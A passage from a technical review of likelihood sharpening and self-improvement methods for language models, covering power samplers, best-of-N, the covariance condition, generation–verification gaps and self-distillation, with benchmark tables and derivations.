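| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
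| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO (trained) | none | none | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, best-of-N with resampling came within one point of Power-SMC on all three models. That supports the claim that the weights add little, but not the stronger claim that ordinary best-of-N is just as good, since Power-SMC beat the best ordinary version by 3.4 points on the base model. Resampling, which copies promising beginnings partway through, seems to help on mathematics. It hurt on GPQA, where best-of-N with resampling scored below sampling at temperature 1/4 on every model.

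The papers that propose these samplers interpret similar numbers differently. Ji and colleagues found that best-of-32 scored 65.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, well below their own sampler's 70.8%. They expected this because choosing the single most likely response does not target the power distribution. They also found that accuracy was sensitive to α, with the best results at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8, which is hard to explain if the samplers ignore α. But α also sets how strongly their method favours probable next tokens, and that could explain the sensitivity. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* presents a particle sampler that reached 80.6% on MATH500 and reports that collapse of the particles strongly predicts wrong answers. If collapse causes the errors, a more faithful sampler would help, but it is equally possible that hard questions cause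 both the collapse and the errors.

Two findings from the papers that introduced the samplers fit Talwar and colleagues' account better. Guo and colleagues tested one version that can restart anywhere in the text and another that stays within the current block. The first produced more likely responses than the Metropolis–Hastings sampler it approximates, and it was more accurate than the second on mathematics and science, though not on programming. Karan and Du's sampler produced responses averaging 679 tokens with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 600 for plain sampling. Raising probabilities to a power normally favours short responses, so one would expect exact samples to be shorter than plain ones.

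### Training a model toward the power distribution

If the samplers do not sample accurately from the power distribution, their results cannot show whether it is a good target. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models to approximate the power distribution directly. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses reinforcement learning with the base model's log-probability as the reward and a penalty for departing from the base model. When the reward and penalty are suitably weighted, the power distribution is the exact optimum of this objective.

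Training starts from the base model at temperature 1/α, so the added parameters only have to learn the lookahead factor ζ. The researchers trained in stages at α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps each and 320 sampled responses per step. Since the result is an explicit model, they could track its KL divergence from the power distribution during training, up to a constant that nobody can compute. They could therefore tell that the model was getting closer to the power distribution, but not how far away it still was.

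Power-RLOO had the best scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. It led best-of-N by 1.4 points on MATH500, or about seven questions, which could easily be luck. Its 4.5-point lead on GPQA, about nine of 198 questions, is only slightly stronger evidence. On Phi-3.5-mini, it trailed Power-SMC by three points on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues conclude that faithful sharpening helps only if the model is already well suited to the task. Three models are little evidence for this, though the weaker claim that closeness to the power distribution does not reliably raise accuracy seems safe. They also write that best-of-N beat their method, Power-RLOO, on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite for both models they could train.

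They also measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO's pass@k fell as α rose, as expected when a distribution concentrates on fewer responses. At α = 1.5, however, it was higher than the unsharpened model's for large k. Mild sharpening apparently brought out correct solutions that the model seldom samples. Power-SMC did badly on this measure, although its developers report that it preserves diversity. The two claims are hard to compare because Talwar and colleagues took all k responses from one population of related particles, while independent runs would have taken far more compute.

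The table has no scores for training on Qwen2.5-7B-Base because the training failed. The model collapsed to very short outputs, since the power distribution magnifies the probability advantage that short responses already have. The instruction-tuned models kept a steady output length because chat training had taught them how long an answer should be. Power-SMC and best-of-N avoided the collapse on the base model, which Talwar and colleagues attribute to the samplers' failure to converge. Their accuracy gains on that model may therefore depend on not reaching the power distribution.

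## When a likely response is also a correct one

The guarantees for sharpening concern only the self-reward, so they do not ensure correct answers. Whether accuracy rises depends on how the self-reward relates to the true reward, which is the score used in evaluation.

### The covariance condition

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward, for example 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The average true reward under the power distribution is

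R(α; x) = Σ_y π_α(y | x) · r*(x, y).

At α = 1 this is the base model's accuracy on prompt x. Tomihari and Sato prove that it changes with α at the rate

∂R/∂α = Cov_{y∼π_α}( r*(x, y), log π_base(y | x) ).

Sharpening a little further raises accuracy if the likelier responses tend to be correct, because the covariance is then positive, and lowers it if they tend to be wrong.

The proof takes two lines. Since π_α(y) is proportional to exp(α · log π_base(y)), differentiating it with respect to α gives

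∂π_α(y)/∂α = π_α(y) · ( log π_base(y) − E_{π_α}[log π_base] ).

Multiplying by r* and summing over responses gives

∂R/∂α = E_{π_α}[ r* · ( log π_base − E_{π_α}[log π_base] ) ],

which is the covariance. If the true reward is the log-probability itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the average log-probability always rises with α.

In the toy model, the average log-probability at α = 1 is −2.10. B1's log-probability is −1.02, which is 1.08 above the average, so if B1 is the correct response, the covariance is 0.36 × 1.08, or about +0.39. A2's log-probability is 0.71 below the average, so if A2 is correct, the covariance is 0.06 × (−0.71), or about −0.04. The table shows how accuracy changes as α rises, under four assumptions about which responses are correct.

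| Correct responses | Covariance at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +0.39 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| A1 | −0.002 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| A1 to A9 | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A response gains probability only while its log-probability is above the current average. That average rises with α, so eventually every response except the most likely one loses probability. A1 is almost exactly at the average when α = 1, and its probability is about to decline. If the correct response to a prompt is fairly likely but not the most likely, a small increase in α can help, but a larger one can undo the gain. This may be one reason why Xiao and colleagues found that the best α differs from question to question.

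In the last row, sharpening turns a model that is right 60% of the time into one that is almost always wrong. Nine different responses give the correct answer and split that 60%, and each is less likely than B1, which is wrong.

For a right-or-wrong reward, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference between the average log-probability of correct responses and the average for incorrect ones, where q is the accuracy under π_α. The factor q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 or 1, so sharpening does little on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

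### Passing the gain to a trained model

Tomihari and Sato also ask how much of the gain survives when a developer trains a model to imitate the power distribution. Let Γ_α be the difference in average true reward between the power distribution and the base model, over all prompts. By the covariance formula, it is the integral of the covariance from 1 to α, averaged over prompts. For any student model q, they prove that

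R(q) − R(π_base) ≥ Γ_α − Δ_r · E_x[ TV(q, π_α) ].

Here R(q) is the student's average true reward and Δ_r is the range of possible rewards, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. The student's gain differs from the teacher's by the difference in their average true rewards, which is at most Δ_r times the total variation distance between them.

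Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, gives a second version:

R(q) − R(π_base) ≥ Γ_α − Δ_r · √( E_x[ D_KL(π_α ‖ q) ] / 2 ).

Fine-tuning on samples from the power distribution minimizes this divergence. The same bound holds for the reversed divergence, D_KL(q ‖ π_α), which Power-RLOO minimizes.

If B1 is correct in the toy model, Γ_α is 0.38 at α = 2. A student at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the power distribution then gains at least 0.28. If the developer knows only that the KL divergence is 0.1, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.16.

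The second version is not very informative for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a student diverges from its teacher by 0.004 per token, the divergence on a 500-token response is 2, which makes the penalty as large as the whole range of the reward. Both versions also assume that only the distribution of the teacher's responses matters, and that it is the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues dispute that the available samplers produce this distribution.

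Tomihari and Sato tested the idea by using Karan and Du's sampler to generate responses to a few hundred training questions, then fine-tuning on those responses. On one graphics processor, generating the training data took more than a day for each model and dataset, and the fine-tuning took less than an hour. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over four runs.

| Model and test | Base, plain sampling | Base, power sampler | Student, plain sampling | Student, temperature 1/4 |
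|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 50.8 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 41.0 | 70.6 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.6 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 54.9 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 10.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
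| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 24.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 22.3 | 30.9 | 26.8 | 29.2 |

With plain sampling, the student beat the base model in every row, so some of the gain does transfer. It is less clear how much of the gain a developer could get by lowering the sampling temperature, without further training. At temperature 1/4, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 68.3% on MATH500, four points above the student with plain sampling and four points below the student at the same low temperature. The tables for the other eight pairs omit this baseline.

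The science results are weaker than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 10% is worse than that, and 27.5% is only slightly better. The student may just have learned to finish its responses with a readable answer.

### Evidence that likely responses are correct

Huang and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 1 from four pairs of model and task and compared the total log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect ones. They report that in all four pairs, a larger share of correct responses than of incorrect ones exceeds any given log-probability. In the figure caption, they note a possible exception for Phi3.5-Mini on the logic puzzles. The four pairs are the promising ones they used for training, so they are probably a favourable sample.

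The plots also pool responses to different prompts, while the covariance condition applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an average log-probability of −50 and 90% correct responses, and the other half are hard, with an average of −150 and 10% correct. Suppose also that log-probability and correctness are unrelated within each prompt. Across all prompts, the correct responses average −60 and the incorrect ones −140. The plot would show a large gap, although sharpening would not raise accuracy on any prompt.

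The advantage of best-of-N over a single random draw is better evidence of a positive covariance within prompts, because it comes from comparing responses to the same prompt. But this advantage is an average over prompts, so the covariance can still be negative on many of them.

As a negative control, Tomihari and Sato ran the power sampler on a network with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.41 to −12.37 while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero, which confirms that a self-reward can rise without any benefit. However, when a model never answers correctly, correctness has zero covariance with every possible self-reward, so the control doesn't show whether this self-reward is a poor one or the model is incapable. GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics is a more informative case, because the model was usually right but selecting by likelihood lowered its accuracy.

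Tomihari and Sato also built artificial rewards whose correlation with the self-reward they could set. Each one mixed the response's standardized self-reward, weighted by a λ between −1 and 1, with a pseudo-random number computed from the response's text, plus some noise. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between the two rewards. This result is largely built into the design, because raising the self-reward also raises the mixture when λ is positive and lowers it when λ is negative. The experiment illustrates the formula but gives no information about correctness.

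In their main results on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling at temperature 1/4 gave a higher average log-probability per token than the power sampler (−0.061 against −0.077) but a lower accuracy (68.3% against 71.4%). Average self-reward is therefore not a reliable way to tell which of two methods is more accurate.

### Length bias and the choice of score

The table compares the total log-probability with three other self-rewards.

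| Self-reward | Work needed to score one response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Add up its token log-probabilities | Favours short responses |
| Log-probability per token | The same, then divide by length | Favours predictable filler |
| Majority vote over final answers | Sample many other responses | Needs comparable answers, and a common mistake can win |
| Model as judge | Generate one or more verdicts | Small models judge their own answers poorly |

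Extra tokens can only lower a response's total log-probability. A 300-token solution whose tokens each have a conditional probability of 0.95 has a log-probability of −15.4, while a ten-token reply whose tokens each have a conditional probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −6.9. The shorter reply is almost 5,000 times as likely, even though each of its tokens is much less likely.

On reasoning tasks, shorter responses are often worse. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing a longer solution gives it more computation and lets it store intermediate results in the text for use in later steps. Selecting by total log-probability, which tends to favor short responses, can therefore steer a model away from the responses in which it reasons best. Training has a stronger effect in the same direction. When Talwar and colleagues trained an untuned base model toward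 the power distribution, its outputs collapsed to very short ones.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this advantage. In the example, the solution scores −0.05 per token and the short reply −0.69. But the average can favor long responses, because adding predictable text raises it. Suppose a wrong 20-token answer has a probability of 0.7 per token, and the model then restates the question for 200 tokens at 0.99 each. The average is −0.04, higher than the 300-token solution's.

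Tomihari and Sato's theory assumes that all responses have the same length, in which case the two scores rank responses identically. Real responses differ in length, and Tomihari and Sato use the score per token in their experiments, so their measurements do not test exactly the quantity in their theorem. In Talwar and colleagues' best-of-N comparison, the choice of score made a clear difference on MATH500 only for the untuned model.

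### Voting on the final answer

A majority vote ignores the wording of responses and counts only their final answers. Huang and colleagues express it as the self-reward

r_self(y | x) = Σ_{y′ with the same final answer as y} π_base(y′ | x),

which is the total probability of all responses that reach the same answer. A developer estimates it by sampling many responses and counting.

Suppose A1 to A9 in the toy model are nine ways of writing a solution with the same final answer, and B1 and B2 reach two other answers. The shared answer has a total probability of 0.6, and B1's answer has 0.36. A majority vote among 50 responses picks the shared answer about 96% of the time, while choosing the most likely of those 50 responses almost always gives B1. Voting therefore corrects the error in the last row of the earlier table if the shared answer is right, but introduces an error if B1's answer is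 right.

Voting can help on mathematics problems because a correct answer can usually be reached in many ways, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. If most attempts make the same mistake, voting picks that wrong answer. Voting generally gave larger gains than using the total log-probability in Huang and colleagues' tests, and it also beat the power samplers in Ji and colleagues' comparison.

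Voting's coverage requirement is also easier to meet. Any response with the winning answer counts as a success, so the expected wait in the toy model is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 draws, instead of 2.8 for B1. But counting votes requires sampling other responses, whereas a model can compute a response's log-probability in one forward pass.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Huang and colleagues did not use it for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because the answers are not single numbers or choices. This form of voting does not work for essays or proofs either.

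### The generation–verification gap

A model can be asked to grade its own responses on any kind of task. Huang and colleagues did not test such grades, but Yuda Song and colleagues did in *Mind the Gap*, which defines a measure of how useful the grades are.

Let f be the model that generates responses and g the model that verifies them, and let w_g(x, y) be a weight that depends on the verdict, for example 1 if g accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Write f[w_g] for the distribution of f's responses after reweighting, and J for the average true reward. The generation–verification gap is

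gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f).

When each response is either right or wrong and the model either accepts or rejects it, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted responses minus the accuracy of all responses. Suppose a model is right half the time and accepts 80% of its correct responses and 40% of its incorrect ones. It accepts 60% of its responses overall, and 67% of those are correct, so the gap is 17 percentage points.

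Song and colleagues note that the gap is positive if the weights and the true reward are positively correlated on every prompt. For a single prompt, the gap equals Cov(w_g, r*) / E[w_g], with the covariance and the expectation taken over f's responses. Filtering by verdicts and raising likelihoods to a power therefore succeed under the same kind of condition, with a different score in the covariance.

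If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. But it filters out nothing, so there is no gap between the accuracy of the accepted answers and the model's original accuracy. Verification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can gain from verifying its own answers.

The gap also depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and its few mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest possible improvement and then averages over prompts. In the example, the relative gap is 0.17/0.5, or about 33%.

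They measured both versions on grade-school and competition mathematics, using Qwen, Llama and Yi models without instruction tuning. For each question, they sampled 128 responses and obtained one verdict on each. They compared several kinds of verdict, including the probability the model gives to the label "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 with written reasons, and a knockout tournament between responses.

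Model size made a large difference. The smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, lacked a positive gap with nearly every kind of verdict, although they solved some of the problems. The same was true of Llama-2 7B, which is larger but older. Verdicts with written reasons always gave medium and large models a positive gap, but label probability sometimes did not, even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. When the verdict was a score with written reasons, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation, with a different slope for each model family.

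When one model generated responses and another verified them, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. This helps explain why the absolute gap has no simple relation to model size in self-improvement, where the two abilities grow together.

Results depend on the task as well as the model. Most models gained nothing on information retrieval, or on reasoning and planning problems beyond their basic abilities. Davidson and colleagues offer a possible explanation for questions of fact. In their experiments, models could neither state nor confirm facts that appeared too rarely in training. They could confirm but not state facts that appeared more often, and could do both once facts appeared often enough. Verification can therefore help only in the middle range. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash became able to do both earliest for well-covered data such as share prices,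 and never fully did so for winning lottery numbers.

However, the two groups use the word "gap" differently. Davidson and colleagues mainly measure how well a model accepts true statements and rejects plausible false ones supplied by someone else. Self-improvement requires a model to reject its own mistakes, which are often the false answers it gives the highest probability, and a model that does well on Davidson and colleagues' test may do poorly at this.

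The accepted responses often differ between kinds of verdict, and Song and colleagues found that combining several kinds could widen the gap. But when they repeatedly trained on the accepted responses, the gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the size of the model, and the responses became less diverse. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise cites evidence that simple generate-and-verify pipelines do not produce sustained improvement. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun et al., 2026) models how such training progresses and finds that a limited amount of outside data has about the same effect on the final result whenever the developer adds it.

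Song and colleagues prefer the gap to the more common measure, improvement after training. Training transfers the gap with some error, so the trained model's gain is at least the gap minus that error, much as in Tomihari and Sato's bound for students. But training can also teach a model to put its answers in the format the test requires, which raises the score without improving reasoning. Because the gap comes from filtering responses the model has already written, it leaves out this effect.

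### Consistency instead of likelihood

All the scores so far rate some of the model's responses above others. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, improve a model without such a score. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to prompts that ask for the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. They replace the original model with the closest coherent one, a step called projection, and measure closeness with Bregman divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and squared distance.

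Suppose a model gives the answer 12 with probability 0.9 to one phrasing of a question and 0.3 to another that is equally common. With squared distance, the closest coherent model gives 12 a probability of 0.6 for both. If 12 is right, the ideal probability is 1, and the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If 12 is wrong, the ideal probability is 0, and the error falls from 0.45 to 0.36. In both cases it falls by 0.09, the squared distance the model moved. Mohri and colleagues use a generalized Pythagorean theorem to prove that projection, which replaces a model with the closest coherent one, never increases the expected divergence from a coherent ideal model. They extend the guarantee to ideals that are only approximately coherent and to projections computed from finite samples.

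Unlike any guarantee for sharpening, this one holds whether or not the model's most probable answer is correct. But a smaller divergence does not always mean higher accuracy. In the example, the average probability of sampling 12 is 0.6 both before and after the projection, so the accuracy of random samples does not change. If a developer always takes the more probable answer, the original model gives 12 for only one phrasing, while the coherent model gives it for both. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 100% if 12 is right and falls from 50% to zero if it is wrong.

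Mohri and colleagues contrast projection, which removes the disagreement among a model's answers from the model itself, with majority voting, which exploits that disagreement when the model is used. They also prove that, conversely, any mechanism with a similar guarantee must in effect be a projection onto a set of models that are coherent in some sense.

The method requires a way to identify equivalent prompts. If a person or a program identifies them, the model receives outside information, so the data-processing argument no longer rules out a gain in information. If the model identifies them itself, its mistakes can cause it to give the same answer to questions that should have different ones.

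## Repeated self-training without a selection score

Some self-training uses no score. The developer samples responses from a model, fine-tunes the model on all of them, and repeats the process with the fine-tuned model. The model often grows more confident, and researchers at Apple report large gains in programming, even though nothing in this loop favours one response over another. Both effects depend on how the developer samples responses and how long training lasts.

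### Why exact samples change nothing on average

Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to response y. Training on y moves θ in the direction that raises log p_θ(y), which is the gradient ∇_θ log p_θ(y). If y comes from the model itself, the average direction is

E_{y∼p_θ}[ ∇_θ log p_θ(y) ] = Σ_y p_θ(y) · ∇_θ p_θ(y) / p_θ(y) = ∇_θ Σ_y p_θ(y) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the toy model, B1 appears in 36% of draws, and each appearance pulls its probability up. The other 64% of draws pull it down by exactly enough to cancel this. The cancellation holds only for the average update. A real update uses a finite sample, so the model still moves at random, but in no preferred direction.

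Any systematic change must therefore come from a departure from this ideal, such as sampling at a lower temperature. If the toy model samples at temperature 0.5 and training copies the result exactly, each round halves the effective temperature. After five rounds, the model behaves like the original at temperature 1/32 and nearly always answers A1. The loop thus converges on the greedy response rather than the most likely one, because temperature sharpens each token separately.

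Truncated sampling is another departure. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping once their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, the toy model's sampler never returns B2, because B1 already has probability 0.9 after B. A model that reproduces these samples exactly gives B1 a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.36.

The third departure is to train on the same sample several times. The argument applies only to a response freshly drawn from the current model, and the first pass has already moved the model toward the response. Suppose a thousand prompts all behave like the toy prompt, and a model memorizes the one response it drew for each. It is then completely certain on every prompt but still gives B1 on only about 36% of them.

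### Five rounds of self-training on one small model

The experiments in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* removed two of these departures, separately and together. In the standard loop, Qwen3-1.7B gave one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions, sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95. The researchers fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes, and the fine-tuned model answered the same questions in the next round. They ran five rounds and tracked the average next-token entropy of the model's answers.

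| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (top-p 0.95, two passes) | 0.795 | 40% |
| No truncation, two passes | 0.856 | 54% |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 0.881 | 60% |
| Top-p 0.95, one pass | 0.944 | 79% |
| No truncation, one pass | 1.003 | 101% |

When both departures were removed, the entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts. That version and the one with just truncation removed were each run only once, while the results for the other versions are averages over three runs.

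Truncation has more effect as the model sharpens. Top-p sampling is greedy at steps where the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95. These made up 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. The researchers attribute most of the sharpening to the second pass, because training twice on half of the answers lost more entropy than training once on all of them, with the same number of training steps. However, halving the data and keeping both passes gave more than half of the improvement that switching to a single pass gave, so the total amount of training also seems to matter.

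The researchers tested each model on 600 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. The probability that a model was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. The original model was 96.3% confident on average, so to measure overconfidence the researchers rescaled its scores to make its average confidence match its accuracy. On that scale, the model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy after the standard loop.

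Adjusting a single temperature each round corrects most of this miscalibration. The researchers chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. For all but one version of the loop, this brought the calibration error within 0.010 of what they got by fitting the temperature to the correct answers. But a temperature cannot repair the drop in accuracy, from 86.7% to 80.0%, on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident.

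A rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model knows more. Accuracy stayed flat, but the test counted only the highest-scoring option, which changing the temperature cannot alter. If a model's likely answers tend to be correct, sharpening could still make its random samples more accurate without changing the test result.

Stable entropy also does not guarantee good calibration. The version whose entropy stayed flat ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice questions. In another single run, training on only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident left its confidence 4.6 points above its accuracy. Training on a random half left the two within 0.3 points of each other. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, so filtering by confidence made the model more confident but not more accurate. This filter selects answers across questions,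 whereas best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt.

Training on two different samples per question improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones, to 0.742, but left the model 6.9 points underconfident. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers left it 19 points underconfident. None of the changes to the loop both improved the ranking and kept the model calibrated, although recalibrating after each round can correct most of the miscalibration.

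### Fine-tuning on raw code

The largest reported gains from unfiltered outputs are in programming. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems and fine-tuned the model on these solutions. They did not run the solutions, and removed only empty responses and single-line stubs. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at temperature 1.6 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. The table gives scores in percent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems.

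| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

All six models improved. The researchers searched for good temperatures on the same 131 problems, so some of the gain may be luck. But Qwen3-30B-Instruct also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an earlier set of 374 problems. Outside competitive programming, the 30-billion-parameter models stayed about level and the smaller ones sometimes got worse. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0%, and Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often wrote a block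 of code instead of a final number.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value that has to follow an equality sign, but the model spreads some probability over many unlikely wrong tokens. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable and lead to different algorithms. A low temperature suppresses the wrong tokens at locks but leaves little variety at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse. Training on truncated samples drawn at a high temperature leads the model to drop the wrong tokens at locks and spread its probability more evenly at forks.

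They derive this from the training loss at a single position. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, K the probability the model gives to S, p_S the model's distribution within S, and q the distribution of the training tokens. At sampling temperature T, the loss is

−log K + (1 − T) · H_{1/T}(p_S) + T · D_KL(q ‖ p_{S,T}) + constant,

where H_{1/T} is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T and p_{S,T} is p_S at temperature T. The first term falls as the model moves probability out of the discarded tail. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so lowering the loss raises the entropy among the surviving tokens. The third term holds the model close to its original preferences and is zero when training starts. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish as well, and nothing pushes the model in any direction. This is the fixed point again.

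In the toy model, the position after B is a lock because one continuation has probability 0.9, and the position after A is a fork because it has nine similar continuations. Suppose the developer samples at temperature 1.5 with top-p 0.8, and training reproduces the sampling distribution exactly. The sampler drops B2 at the lock and one of the nine continuations at the fork. The probability of B1 rises from 0.36 to 0.43, and the remaining responses at the fork become closer in probability.

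Whether this counts as sharpening depends on the balance between the two changes. In the toy example, the average log-probability of a response under the base model rises from −2.10 to −1.97, so this is mild sharpening by the definition. Without truncation, the same temperature would lower the average to −2.15, which is the opposite of sharpening. Zhang and colleagues found that training concentrated Qwen3-30B-Instruct's probability on its top-ranked tokens, but they did not report the log-probabilities of whole responses. Pass@5 rose more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models, whereas concentrating probability on a single response would narrow the gap between the two scores. But mild sharpening can raise pass@k, as Talwar and colleagues found at α = 1.5.

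One of their experiments fits the sharpening account badly. The researchers sampled at temperature 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Fine-tuning on these samples still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%. Correct programs in the training data can hardly explain that gain. Exact imitation can't explain it either, because a model that reproduced the sampling distribution exactly would behave like the base model at a higher temperature, and the base model scored no more than 43.5% at any temperature they tried.

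They also argue that no sampling settings can make the base model match the trained model, which beat the base model with its best-tuned settings by 11.8 points in their tests. Their proof covers samplers that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each. A model that perfectly learned the distribution of the truncated samples, and was itself sampled with truncation, would be equivalent to the base model with these steps applied twice, which requires no training. They did not include this two-stage sampler in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 11.8-point gain requires training.

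The result also does not hold in every setting. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions, sampled at temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.95, and the model then scored lower than before on both sets of LiveCodeBench problems. Their temperature was below 1, which by Zhang and colleagues' formula sharpens the forks instead of flattening them, and their truncation was lighter. But temperature alone may not explain the difference, because Llama improved in Zhang and colleagues' tests after sampling that was also at temperature 0.8, with stronger truncation. The starting models and the training questions also differed.

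Filtering reversed the loss and raised scores above the starting point. Lee and Liang had the model check its own solutions in three ways, repeating the checks, and kept only the solutions that passed every time. Their headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum of 10.0 points on one test and 6.7 on another, so the average gain is about half as large.

### Self-verified training by model size

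A developer who adds a selection score deliberately moves the model away from the fixed point, and the gain then depends on how good the model's verdicts are. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* measured this on logic puzzles in which each person always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who lies. A model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. Direct preference optimization then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, raising the probability of the accepted one relative to the rejected one.

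The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives accuracy in percent for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. "With revision" means that the model also rewrote its solutions in response to its own criticism. The last column gives results from training with the true answers instead of the model's verdicts.

| Model size | Before | Own verdicts | With revision | True answers |
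|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The column for the model's own verdicts shows the best of four acceptance thresholds, and the other three lowered the smallest model's accuracy. With revision, the largest model reached 98.5% of the accuracy it got from true answers and about 87% of the improvement.

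The researchers suggest that a model needs a base accuracy of roughly 30% before training on its own verdicts helps more than it hurts. The evidence for a threshold is thin, because no Gemma model had a base accuracy between 7.8% and 31%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 17.3% and rose to 19.4% with its own verdicts, compared with 30.6% with true answers. This result fits equally well with a benefit that grows gradually with base accuracy. Weaker models may benefit less because they recognize fewer correct solutions. Out of 50 correct solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 and the 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16, so the smaller model had fewer good examples to learn from.

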